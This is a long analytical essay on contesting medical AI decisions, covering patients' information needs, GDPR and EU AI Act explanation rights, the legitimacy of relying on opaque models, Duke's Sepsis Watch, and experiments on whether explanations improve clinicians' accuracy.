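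Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, call the bare right to contest a decision "empty", because objecting does not help a patient who lacks the information to say why they disagree. (This is Søren Holm, not the Holm who described the Explanation View.) The patient also needs someone with the power to change the decision. In a framework by Alfrink and colleagues, summarized in *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis*, explanations are only one of five features that make a system contestable. The others are built-in safeguards, interactive control, requests for human review, and tools for outside scrutiny.

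### Four things that could be wrong

What the patient needs to know depends on what they are challenging:

- *A wrong input.* The record lists an insulin prescription that belongs to someone else.
- *An unsuitable model.* The record is right, but the model does not work well for patients like this one, or it predicts something other than what the doctor needs to know.
- *A wrong inference.* The record is right and the model generally works, but this patient's kidneys are healthy.
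- *A wrong choice of treatment.* The 60% is a fair estimate, but postponing the scan is the wrong response to it.

A bar chart is most useful for challenging a decision based on a wrong input. A patient who sees that the longest bar is for "insulin prescription" may say at once that they have never taken insulin. In the two-feature model from earlier, deleting the false entry lowers this patient's risk from 60% to 20%. Postponing the scan then makes sense only if the dye's harm to diseased kidneys would be more than five times the harm of the delay, up from 1.7 times. The patient could also have found the mistake in a plain list of inputs, but few people would check hundreds of entries, and the chart gives them a place to start.

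An attribution chart can also lead the patient to overlook a mistake that matters. Suppose the hypertension entry is false because the patient was nervous when a nurse measured their blood pressure. If the comparison patient has hypertension too, the bar for hypertension has zero length, and the patient sees no reason to question an entry that doubled the score. Once somebody does question it, rerunning the model on the corrected record shows exactly how much the error changed the score, without any attribution. The chart also has no bar for information the model never used, such as last month's normal kidney tests, which may be the patient's best argument.

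Charts rarely show that a model is unsuitable. The patients who took insulin only briefly, because of steroid treatment, have the same bars as other patients with the same entries, even if only one in ten of the steroid patients has kidney disease. The insulin bar might prompt such a patient to mention the steroids, which would be a good ground for a challenge. But the doctor would have to know why insulin predicts kidney disease to see why the steroids matter.

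A model can also be unsuitable because of what it predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that an algorithm widely used in American health care was biased against Black patients. Ploug and Holm report that fixing the bias would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted future costs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Race was not an input, so even a perfectly faithful chart would have had no bar for it. The other bars would have explained a prediction of cost, when the model should have been predicting illness.

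The chart usually doesn't help a patient contest a wrong inference, because patients with healthy kidneys can have the same bars as patients with the disease. A chart can help in some cases, such as when it shows that a pneumonia model relied on an X-ray machine's mark. But this shows only that the prediction had a poor basis, and the patient may still have pneumonia.

Finally, the patient might accept the 60% and still want the scan, perhaps because it would check for cancer and they fear the wait more than the dye. Information about the model would not help settle that objection.

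### Ploug and Holm's four dimensions

Ploug and Holm think that a demand for explainable AI in diagnosis is best understood as a demand for effective contestability. Unlike Holzinger and colleagues, who want explanations to produce causal understanding in an expert, they start from the patient. Patients have a right to privacy, and a right to protect themselves from harm and discrimination. From these rights, Ploug and Holm derive 13 pieces of information, in four dimensions:

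| Dimension | What the patient can ask |
|---|---|
| Use of data | What types of personal data did the system use, and where did they come from? |
| Bias | What data did the developers train it on, who labeled those data, and what biases did they test for? |
| Performance | How accurate is it, and how do they know? Which inputs were key to this diagnosis? What are the alternatives, and how likely are they? What would lead to a reconsideration? |
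| Division of labor | What did the AI do, what did the staff do, and who is responsible? |

Only one of the 13, the key inputs, resembles a feature attribution. Ploug and Holm include it because they think contesting a diagnosis merely because the system might perform poorly "makes little sense". Every patient with a score of 60% could point out that 40 in 100 such patients are healthy, and the doctor would have no reason to treat any one of them differently. A useful objection has to identify something the doctor should have considered.

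They do not expect doctors to explain all this to every patient, since most will be satisfied with an ordinary explanation. But the doctor must always disclose the use of AI advice, and developers and hospitals must be able to supply the rest if a patient objects. For bias, this can include investigating the individual case, for example by altering some of the patient's data and checking whether the result changes. That test would detect a model's direct use of race, but it would miss the bias in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because that algorithm did not take race as an input.

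Ploug and Holm argue that their requirements don't reduce accuracy, because a black box can meet them. This is true of the information about data sources, testing and staff. Identifying the key inputs is harder. A hospital with a black box would probably have to use a method like SHAP, and two correct SHAP charts can rank the same patient's features differently if they use different comparisons. To meet this requirement properly, the hospital would have to say which comparison it used.

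The account is also mostly about information. A patient could receive all 13 answers and still find nobody willing to reconsider the decision. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* fills part of this gap by requiring that clinicians be able to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of an AI-mediated decision.

Earlier researchers had proposed designing the software so that doctors can challenge its decisions. Ploug and Holm mention a few of these ideas, such as introducing a system in phases so that expert users can help correct it, letting users trace a summary score back to its components, and recording users' disagreements with the system. Recording disagreements takes little effort and could be very useful, because one doctor's doubts about the 60% may look like a personal opinion, but 50 recorded objections about patients on steroids would point to a fault in the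 model.

### Questions that current methods leave open

In later work, Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, list questions that patients might reasonably ask after a diagnosis involving AI. They can be grouped by subject:

- *The diagnosis.* Why do you think I have this disease? Does all the evidence point to it? What alternatives did you consider?
- *The doctor's use of the AI.* What did it advise, and why did you follow that advice or reject it?
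- *The system.* How good is it? What does it know about me, and from where? Is it racially biased? Who developed it, and do they have a conflict of interest? Has anyone tested it on a population like mine?
- *A comparison.* Why this disease and not the one I expected? Why did my neighbor's doctor reach a different diagnosis from the same symptoms?
- *The output.* Can you explain the AI's advice?

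A bar chart directly addresses only the last of these questions, though it might help answer a few others. Ploug and Holm attribute such questions to three states of mind: a patient may want more certainty before making a serious decision, be surprised by the diagnosis, or suspect that something has gone wrong. They think a suspicious patient often wants to contest the outcome more than to understand it. They expect an explanation from current methods to affect that patient's grounds "only rarely", because the suspicion is usually about the individual case rather than the system's internal workings.

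This goes a little too far, because Ploug and Holm describe LIME as giving a general account of which features matter for a diagnosis, when it actually explains a single prediction. In one of their examples, a patient is told that a feature is important for the diagnosis but knows that they never had the test that would supply it. This would only be puzzling in a general account, but in an explanation of the patient's own prediction it is strong evidence that the input was wrong. The value may belong to someone else, or the software may have filled a gap with a typical figure, as Kishore and Navaneethan did with blood tests in their diabetes data.

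Their point about comparisons is stronger. A doctor usually reaches a diagnosis by asking which disease best explains the symptoms, and can therefore say why the diagnosis is not another disease. Most AI systems do not explicitly weigh alternatives this way. SHAP compares the patient with other patients rather than comparing possible diseases. If the neighbor had only hypertension, SHAP could show that the insulin prescription accounts for the whole 40-point difference between the two scores, but not why the patient has kidney disease instead of another condition with similar symptoms.

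The list is Ploug and Holm's judgment of what patients are likely to ask. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* provides some evidence from focus groups with patients. Participants wanted to be able to dispute an AI's recommendations and correct its errors, as Ploug and Holm would expect. But they were also uncomfortable relying on a recommendation if they could not evaluate its rationale themselves, so some patients do want an explanation of the output.

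A bar chart explaining the model's output might not help patients much. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding and using the health information they need, and warns that more technical detail can lead patients to give up and defer to the doctor. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. A hospital could provide all of this for the kidney model without the chart.

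### Second opinions and fresh tests

A skeptic could say that none of this matters much, because patients have always been able to contest a diagnosis by getting a second opinion or another test. A normal result on a new kidney test greatly lowers the risk, whatever the model relied on. Blackman and Veerapen think advocates of explainability confuse black boxes with *autonomous* systems. If a human decides with the help of a black box, the patient can still question and appeal the process that the human used.

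The skeptic is right when the inference about the patient's present condition is wrong. Good evidence about the kidneys is a better objection than anything in a chart about the model. Doctors can use the same approach. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma identify three proposals for what to do when a clinician and an AI disagree: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another human. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends first examining the inputs, the evidence, any missing features and the system's intended use, then seeking another method or a second opinion if the stakes justify it.

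Asking the system to reconsider is a poor way to challenge its decision. *A Relational Framework* describes a test of ten large language models on written medical cases. When researchers asked "Are you sure?" without giving any new information, overall accuracy fell because the models changed more correct diagnoses to incorrect ones than the reverse.

But second opinions and new tests do not cover everything a patient might want to challenge. A second doctor working from the same record will see the same false insulin prescription. A test can check whether the patient has kidney disease now, but if the 60% were the risk of developing it within five years, no test today could prove the model wrong. Tom, whom an algorithm placed low in the transplant queue, would gain little from another opinion about his kidneys, because everyone agrees that he needs a transplant. He is contesting his rank,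 so he needs to know what the ranking is based on.

Tests also take time and money, and a hospital may want a reason before it orders one. An attribution can help by showing, for example, that the score depends on a drug the patient has never taken, which is a better reason than the general point that computers make mistakes. A successful second opinion also corrects only one patient's diagnosis, and the model goes on making the same error with others. So patients and doctors can often do without an explanation of the output, but they still need much of the information on Ploug and Holm's list.

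### The GDPR and two court rulings

In the European Union, the main legal right to contest an automated decision comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent, but a person who has consented can still demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Such a decision can use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

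Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Ankolekar points out that most clinical AI falls outside it because a clinician formally makes the decision. Human oversight, which is supposed to protect patients, can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation.

The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that gives banks scores for how likely people are to repay their loans. The banks made the lending decisions, but they almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank's decision depends heavily on it.

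Van Kolfschooten explains in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024) that it is uncertain how far this extends to medicine. European data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement, which means the person must be competent and able to change the decision. If a hospital's booking system postponed every scan for patients with scores above 50%, and doctors merely confirmed the postponements, the kidney score would look a lot like SCHUFA's. If the doctor weighs the 60% score against the patient's test results, Article 22 probably does not apply.

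The protection has limits even where it applies. Van Kolfschooten notes that asking for human involvement is separate from asking for a different outcome, and that a hospital could in principle settle a dispute automatically. Human review may also come too late to prevent harm, for example after a surgical robot has operated. The GDPR does not entitle anyone to treatment without AI.

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR also gives people a right to an explanation. The phrase appears only in the preamble, which is not binding. But people who are subject to automated decisions have a binding right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what this means. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that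 the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, and its ruling does not require a feature attribution. In the two-feature model, the hospital would tell the patient that the risk would be 20% without the insulin prescription and 30% without the hypertension. Subtracting SHAP's bars can give the wrong figures, so a hospital following the Court's suggestion should rerun the model on the altered record. A SHAP chart might still be acceptable as part of an explanation if it were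 faithful and someone explained it in plain language, but neither ruling concerned medicine or tested such a chart.

According to van Kolfschooten, the European Data Protection Board's guidance says that people should learn which considerations go into a decision and how much weight each has *on a general level*. This is closer to a global explanation of the model than to a bar chart for one patient.

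Patients can challenge a wrong input without relying on Article 22. The GDPR also gives people a right to see the personal data an organization holds about them and to have inaccurate data corrected, whether or not a computer made the decision. So the patient who never took insulin can ask the hospital to correct the record even if a doctor made the final decision about the scan.

### Which medical systems the AI Act covers

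Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must significantly affect them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not have to be solely automated, so the right still applies when a doctor is involved.

But Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and most medical AI is high-risk under a different part of the Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that AI-enabled medical devices qualify under Article 6(1) and Annex I, which lists the EU's existing product safety laws. The kidney model would normally be a medical device of this kind, so its patients would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Ankolekar describes the Act as giving patients a legal basis to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations,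 which makes the right sound broader than it is.

Article 86 does not explicitly exclude decisions made with AI medical devices, although Van Kolfschooten writes that it does. Annex III lists a few health-related uses, including triage of emergency patients, public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services, and pricing of health insurance. A triage tool can also be a medical device. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that the European Union adopted in July 2026, expressly provides for systems that fall under both annexes. It specifies which safety assessment the maker must follow but does not remove such systems from Annex III. Article 86 therefore probably covers an emergency triage tool even if it is also a medical device.

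The starting date is less clear. The Act has generally applied since August 2, 2026, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended timetable, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the Omnibus postponed the high-risk classification rules to December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I. A hospital could argue that no system is legally "high-risk" until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 before then. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A patient in an emergency department may therefore have to wait years to use a right that is formally in force.

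Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It does not require a feature attribution either. Suppose a triage nurse makes a patient wait because a model gave a low urgency score and the patient's blood pressure was normal. The hospital would have to explain how the nurse used the score and what else mattered. A bar chart of feature attributions could add detail about the score, but it would not by itself describe the model's role or the nurse's decision.

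Article 13, a different part of the Act, will give doctors some help. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. For medical devices under Annex I, this requirement starts on August 2, 2028. A developer might well offer SHAP charts to comply, but the article does not prescribe any method, and it gives patients no right to see the charts. The duty may also shrink before it begins. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify where the duty can be limited because existing product laws, such as those on medical devices, already provide equivalent protection.

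## Legitimacy: when a clinic or health system may rely on a model

A patient could accept the doctor's reasons for postponing the scan, find no mistake to contest, and still ask what gives the hospital the right to use this software on its patients. This is a question of *legitimacy*, the standing of a person or institution to make a decision in a given way, even for people who disagree with the result.

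Legitimacy depends mostly on how a decision is made. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* adopts the philosopher David Estlund's idea that a state is legitimate if the process behind its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. A decision can therefore be correct without being legitimate. For example, a surgeon who removes a tumor after the patient has refused the operation may save the patient's life but has no right to operate.

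The opposite can happen too. Buijsman cites John Rawls's example of criminal trials, which are a just procedure if they convict the guilty and free the innocent often enough. A court that follows the procedure will still sometimes convict an innocent person.

Even a well-run hospital with a good reputation has to show that it may use the kidney model in this particular way. The philosopher Brinkmann points out that a generally legitimate institution may sometimes act illegitimately, and that some of what an illegitimate institution does may still be justified.

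### The argument from public reason

Da Silva considers the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's argument the most complete version of the "political response", although he rejects it. It relies on *public reason*, Rawls's idea that people who exercise political power must justify it with reasons that citizens can accept whatever their religion or philosophy. Applied to medicine, the argument goes like this:

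1. Institutions owe people acceptable reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests.
2. Health is a vital interest, so this applies to medical decisions.
3. If a model contributed to a decision, nobody can give the reasons for it without explaining how the model reached its output.
4. Nobody can explain how a black-box model reached its output.
5. So a hospital that bases medical decisions on a black-box model acts illegitimately.

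Maclure wants the law to require organizations to show that they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions about people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities. Critics often object that doctors can't fully explain their decisions either. Maclure replies that doctors do not work in isolation, and that courts, reviews and appeals make up for gaps in any one person's reasoning. Maclure sees nothing comparable for opaque software.

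Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, derives a similar demand from democratic theory. To govern, for Lazar, is to settle, implement and enforce the norms that determine how an institution functions. Lazar thinks that governing, however good its aims, is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can work out that they are being governed legitimately. This is the "publicity requirement". Some philosophers disagree, and think a government could be legitimate even if ordinary people had no way to know it.

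The publicity requirement need not extend to every output. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) accepts that the public must be able to recognize power as rightful, but requires only that the framework governing a system be public and come with reasons ordinary people can understand.

### Reasons for adopting a tool

Da Silva disputes the third premise. He argues that public reason requires good reasons for decisions and opportunities to challenge them, and that health systems already have ways of providing both. It has never required full transparency about how medical tools work. A new tool typically goes through clinical trials, ethics boards and a regulator's review of its safety and efficacy. In a public system, officials may also assess its costs and benefits before they pay for it, and doctors who use it must follow professional guidelines. Each stage produces reasons for or against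 using the tool.

This seems right. Most patients could understand a reason like "In a trial at three hospitals, patients did better when doctors used this score", which includes nothing about how the model works internally. Da Silva goes further and imagines a tool that has performed well for years, on varied populations, and has never needed the extra audits its developers agreed to. If a SHAP analysis then gave an odd account of how the tool used its inputs, he would investigate but keep the tool on the market.

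Real tools often have a weaker record. Da Silva concedes that critics consider regulators' standards of evidence too low and that some tools are never reviewed. He wants regular independent audits, and stricter evidence requirements before launch for models that keep learning. He also limits his defense to "at least lower risk" tools. He is right that bar charts would not fix a weak review process, but a hospital cannot cite regulatory review to justify using a tool that was never reviewed.

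Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the medical records company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently (Theunissen and Browning 2022, *Putting explainable AI in context*). Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at first, because the alternatives were hearsay and unreviewed studies. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and medical knowledge had all changed, and relying on the untested algorithm was no longer acceptable.

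A lack of alternatives may also matter in ordinary times. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review, reports an argument by Kempt and colleagues that better access to care could justify a lower standard of explainability in regions with few medical experts, until access to experts is more equal.

### A diagnosis and a place in the queue

A patient diagnosed with kidney disease can refuse treatment or see another doctor. Da Silva notes that people rarely regard healthcare providers as political authorities, so public reason may not apply to them directly. Informed consent rules generally require doctors to disclose the risks and benefits of a treatment and its alternatives, but not how the treatment works. Da Silva thinks doctors should probably also disclose that a model is opaque, along with any odd results from its audits. Legitimacy does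 not seem to require disclosing much more about how the model works.

Tom, whom an algorithm placed low in the queue for a kidney, has no such options. He cannot refuse his place, and moving him up would move someone else down. Whoever loses out needs a reason other than their own consent to accept the result. According to some publications in the systematic review, the greater a decision's moral consequences, the more justification it needs.

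Ranking patients also resembles governing much more than diagnosis does. Lazar observes that software concentrates power, because the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness. A company that sold ranking software to many hospitals would have similar influence over who gets a bed.

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin proposed the most widely used test of legitimacy for rationing decisions. The decisions must be public, rest on relevant reasons that the people involved can be expected to accept, and be open to appeal. Regulation must guarantee all three conditions. Da Silva argues that opaque AI can pass the test, since health systems already fund drugs that nobody fully understands.

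The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because doctors can state who should get lithium even though researchers may not know how it works. When a model ranks patients for a kidney transplant, the rule for deciding who gets the kidney may itself be unknown.

Da Silva's reply works well for a model that estimates an outcome named in a public rule, but badly for one that imitates past decisions. Suppose a health authority announces that kidneys will go to the patients who stand to gain the most years of life, and a black box estimates those years. People can debate the rule, and researchers can test the estimates. But if the model learned to rank patients by imitating past decisions, nobody has stated a rule. Tom can't find out whether his place in the ranking rests on relevant reasons, and an appeal panel would have nothing to check it against.

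Estimates can be biased even when the rule is public, as they were with the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Da Silva points out that the researchers found this bias even though the system was not explainable. A health authority could help others find such bias by publishing a model's inputs and its results for different groups of patients.

### One patient's chart and everyone's rule

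A hospital might offer Tom a SHAP chart of his own score instead of a published rule. The chart would give him some information but not the criteria, and a small example shows why.

Suppose patients move up the queue by collecting points, including one for each month of waiting. Under a simple rule, urgent patients get 30 extra points and patients who are a good match for the organ get 20. Under a bonus rule, urgency adds 20 points and a good match adds 10, but patients with both get another 20. A new patient with both gets 50 points under either rule. Compared with a new patient who has neither, SHAP gives urgency 30 points and the match 20 under both rules, so its charts for the two rules are identical.

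The two rules can rank other people differently. Suppose Tom is urgent but a poor match and has just joined the queue. He gets 30 points under the simple rule and 20 under the bonus rule. Someone who is neither urgent nor a good match but has waited 25 months has 25 points, so Tom is ahead of that person under the simple rule and behind under the bonus rule. The new patient's chart is accurate, but it doesn't show which rule the hospital uses.

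With enough charts, someone could work out the rule, but publishing it would be simpler. Even knowing the rule, Tom might argue that urgency should count for more than a long wait, and no attribution contains a reason for or against that. Charts may be more useful to auditors. A long bar for a patient's zip code, for example, could expose a criterion that no health authority would defend in public. Da Silva accepts LIME and SHAP as parts of an audit, as long as a tool's approval does not depend on them.

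### Shared decisions

In ordinary care, a doctor's authority to treat someone comes largely from the patient's consent, so it matters how well the patient understands the choice. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that black-box models make this understanding hard to achieve. Patient-centered medicine treats patients as people with their own values and as equal partners in decisions. Bjerring and Busch are concerned about the partnership, but they see no obvious threat to respect for patients' values, because doctor and patient can still discuss what the patient cares about.

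They assume that AI systems will eventually be more accurate and better informed than any doctor, which would normally oblige doctors to follow the systems. In their example, a network that uses hundreds of variables estimates that a patient called Mary has a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. Mary asks why *her* risk is so high. The doctor can only answer that the network is very reliable, so the two cannot deliberate using shared information.

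Bjerring and Busch anticipate the objection that ordinary medicine is opaque too. A doctor may not understand how a blood test works, but some expert does. For a drug that no expert understands, the doctor can at least tell the patient who took part in the trials and what the results were. They think a black box may offer nothing comparable, since it could rely on an incomprehensible mixture of education, coffee consumption, hair color and holidays in Italy.

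The contrast between drugs and black boxes is not convincing as it stands. As with the drug, a hospital can say who a model was tested on and how well it performed for people like Mary. The hospital can't say how the model combined the variables, but it can't say how the drug works either. The real problem is that Mary lacks an account of her own case, which matters most when she has to choose between treatments. Bjerring and Busch admit that their cases are extreme and that many medical systems will be much less opaque.

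Bjerring has since joined Hatherley and colleagues in defending post hoc explanations. A list of features might well help a patient when the model has four inputs. But Bjerring and Busch doubted that anyone could make practical use of an interpretation of a network like Mary's if it listed 1,237 variables and their ranges.

### Explaining the institution

Theunissen and Browning proposed the *institutional explanation*, which Hatherley and colleagues recommend alongside post hoc explanations. It covers the system's design, where the system is unreliable and when its next audit is due. Theunissen and Browning compare accuracy scores and bar charts to a surgical consent form. Patients trust a surgeon because of the training, licensing and peer oversight behind the form, and without that trust the form would not reassure them.

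Such an explanation has to cover how the system performs in real clinics. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on well-lit, centered photographs. In practice many photographs were blurred or badly lit, so the system often could not read them and became a burden to the nurses.

A friend of either Theunissen or Browning had finished a grueling course of chemotherapy when the medical staff recommended another round, because a model predicted that it would make the cancer less likely to return. They could not tell her how developers had trained the model, which cancers it worked best for, or when anyone had last evaluated it. She was weighing the benefit against the misery of more chemotherapy, and she found the staff very pushy. This is one second-hand anecdote, but the missing information is easy to identify, and a bar chart explaining the model's prediction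 would include very little of it.

The proposal has two weaknesses as an account of legitimacy. First, the institution that explains itself has an interest in being trusted, so someone independent has to check what it says. Second, Theunissen and Browning address their explanations mainly to medical professionals, who are supposed to pass them on to patients. They acknowledge that patients in an overcrowded hospital may never learn that a model helped decide their priority.

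### Sepsis Watch

Duke University's hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, which uses a deep-learning model, without trying to explain the model's outputs. *The Human Body is a Black Box* describes how the team tried to earn trust in other ways. Every hour, the model estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis. A specialist nurse uses a tablet to see which patients have the highest scores and phones the emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat. The nurse may not diagnose sepsis independently.

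The team had reason to be careful because an earlier alert system had fired more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff canceled 86% of its notifications. Sepsis Watch shows scores above 60% in red, but only about one in five patients above that threshold actually has sepsis. A nurse who mistook the score for a probability would greatly overestimate the patient's risk, so knowing how often high-scoring patients have sepsis is more useful than knowing which features raised the score.

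Front-line staff received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, designed like a drug label. It states what the model predicts, how well it performed, and where not to use it, including in intensive care. It warns that the model does not explain its high scores, and says hospitals should stop using it if its performance gets worse. The team ran the system silently for three months before launch, registered a clinical trial in advance, and discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets. An external board monitored safety, and a committee of hospital leaders met monthly to address staff concerns.

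Some of the most useful work was unplanned, such as nurses reading a patient's full record before phoning so that they could answer the doctor's questions. The team concluded, much as Buijsman does, that clinical decisions need explanations but model outputs do not, and found that connecting outputs to decisions takes considerable work.

Most of the evidence on Sepsis Watch comes from the people who built it, although an independently funded anthropologist also conducted interviews and observations. The evidence that staff came to trust the system is stronger than the evidence that patients benefited. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that compliance with SEP-1, a national protocol for treating sepsis, has doubled since the system launched in November 2018. But CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes research that raises doubts about whether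 following SEP-1 reduces deaths.

Trust earned at Duke also doesn't automatically extend to other hospitals. The Model Facts sheet includes an instruction for new users to test the model on their own patients first. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on data from the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system.

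Patients had little direct say in the project. A research ethics board reviewed it on their behalf, and the team relied on emergency doctors to maintain patients' trust during ordinary care. That may be enough for a tool that prompts a phone call and leaves the decision to a doctor. If the same score decided who got the last intensive-care bed, the patient who was denied it would also need a published rule and someone to appeal to.

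## What experiments show about explanations and clinicians' decisions

For a doctor looking at the 60%, whether the figure is right for this patient is a more immediate concern than legitimacy. Defenders of explanations expect the bar chart to make doctors more willing to accept a correct prediction and quicker to reject a wrong one. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians cases with known answers and varying what appears on the screen.

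A test of explanations can easily make them look better than they are. If researchers compare clinicians who see a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who have no AI, any improvement may come entirely from the prediction. If the model is always right, a display that makes clinicians believe every prediction will look like a success. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in that pilot was correct.

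### Biased models and unknown flaws

AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) summarizes the best-known experiment, which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including lab results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that two cases came without AI, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which mark the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

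Some predictions came from ordinary models and others from deliberately biased ones, such as a model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps therefore recovered about two points, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have done slight harm or reversed more than half of the drop in accuracy.

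This result is disappointing because the heat maps did give clinicians who noticed the clue in them a good reason to discount the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a heat map shows only which area influenced the model, and on a chest X-ray the bones lie over the lungs, so a clinician could easily assume that the model had found something in the lungs.

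Clinicians may also need to know what kind of flaw to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a text tag or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some of the participants about possible irrelevant signals.

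Without the warning, the flawed model got a median rating of 4 from people who saw only its predictions and 3 from people who also saw explanations, so the explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. With the warning, only one of the three types of explanation led people to reject the model, with a median rating of 2. That type measures how strongly a concept affects the predictions, but the user has to name the concept first.

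This experiment used dog breeds rather than medical cases, and its participants weren't clinicians. But a hospital checking a new model is in a similar position, because it also doesn't know which flaw to look for. If a model has learned to react to a tag on some X-rays, a heat map for an X-ray without the tag may look normal.

### What the explanation adds to the prediction

Researchers can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction only if they also test the prediction alone. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heat map.

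In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues used the same three stages with ten sonographers, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The explanations compared each image with typical examples. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Each physician received one of four displays: a prediction with the model's confidence but no explanation, a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model from 2023.

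| Participants and task | Without AI | Change with the prediction alone | Change with prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, respiratory failure (ordinary models) | 73% correct | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Neurosurgeons, brain scans | 82.5% correct | +5.2 points | +6.0 points |
| Primary care physicians, skin disease (written explanations) | 11.5% correct | +25.8 points | +17.7 points |
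| Sonographers, age of a fetus | 23.5 days' average error | −7.8 days | −9.2 days |

The prediction accounts for most of the improvement in every row. The explanation added a little in three rows and apparently reduced the benefit in the other, but all of these differences could be due to chance. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's report on the skin study, says that clinicians "performed best" with only a prediction. That is true of the averages, but adding written explanations could have made performance anywhere from 21 points worse to 4 points better.

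A statistically non-significant result is weak evidence that explanations have no effect, especially in a study of ten people. Some larger studies have found a benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas, and their accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explainable AI than with standard AI. The explanations used the vocabulary of dermatology, which may have helped.

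A study of brain scans also found a benefit. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 participants from ten countries look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Fifty of them were radiologists, and the rest were doctors from other fields or medical trainees. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations made participants less likely to dismiss correct advice. They also improved accuracy and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding, but they did not save time.

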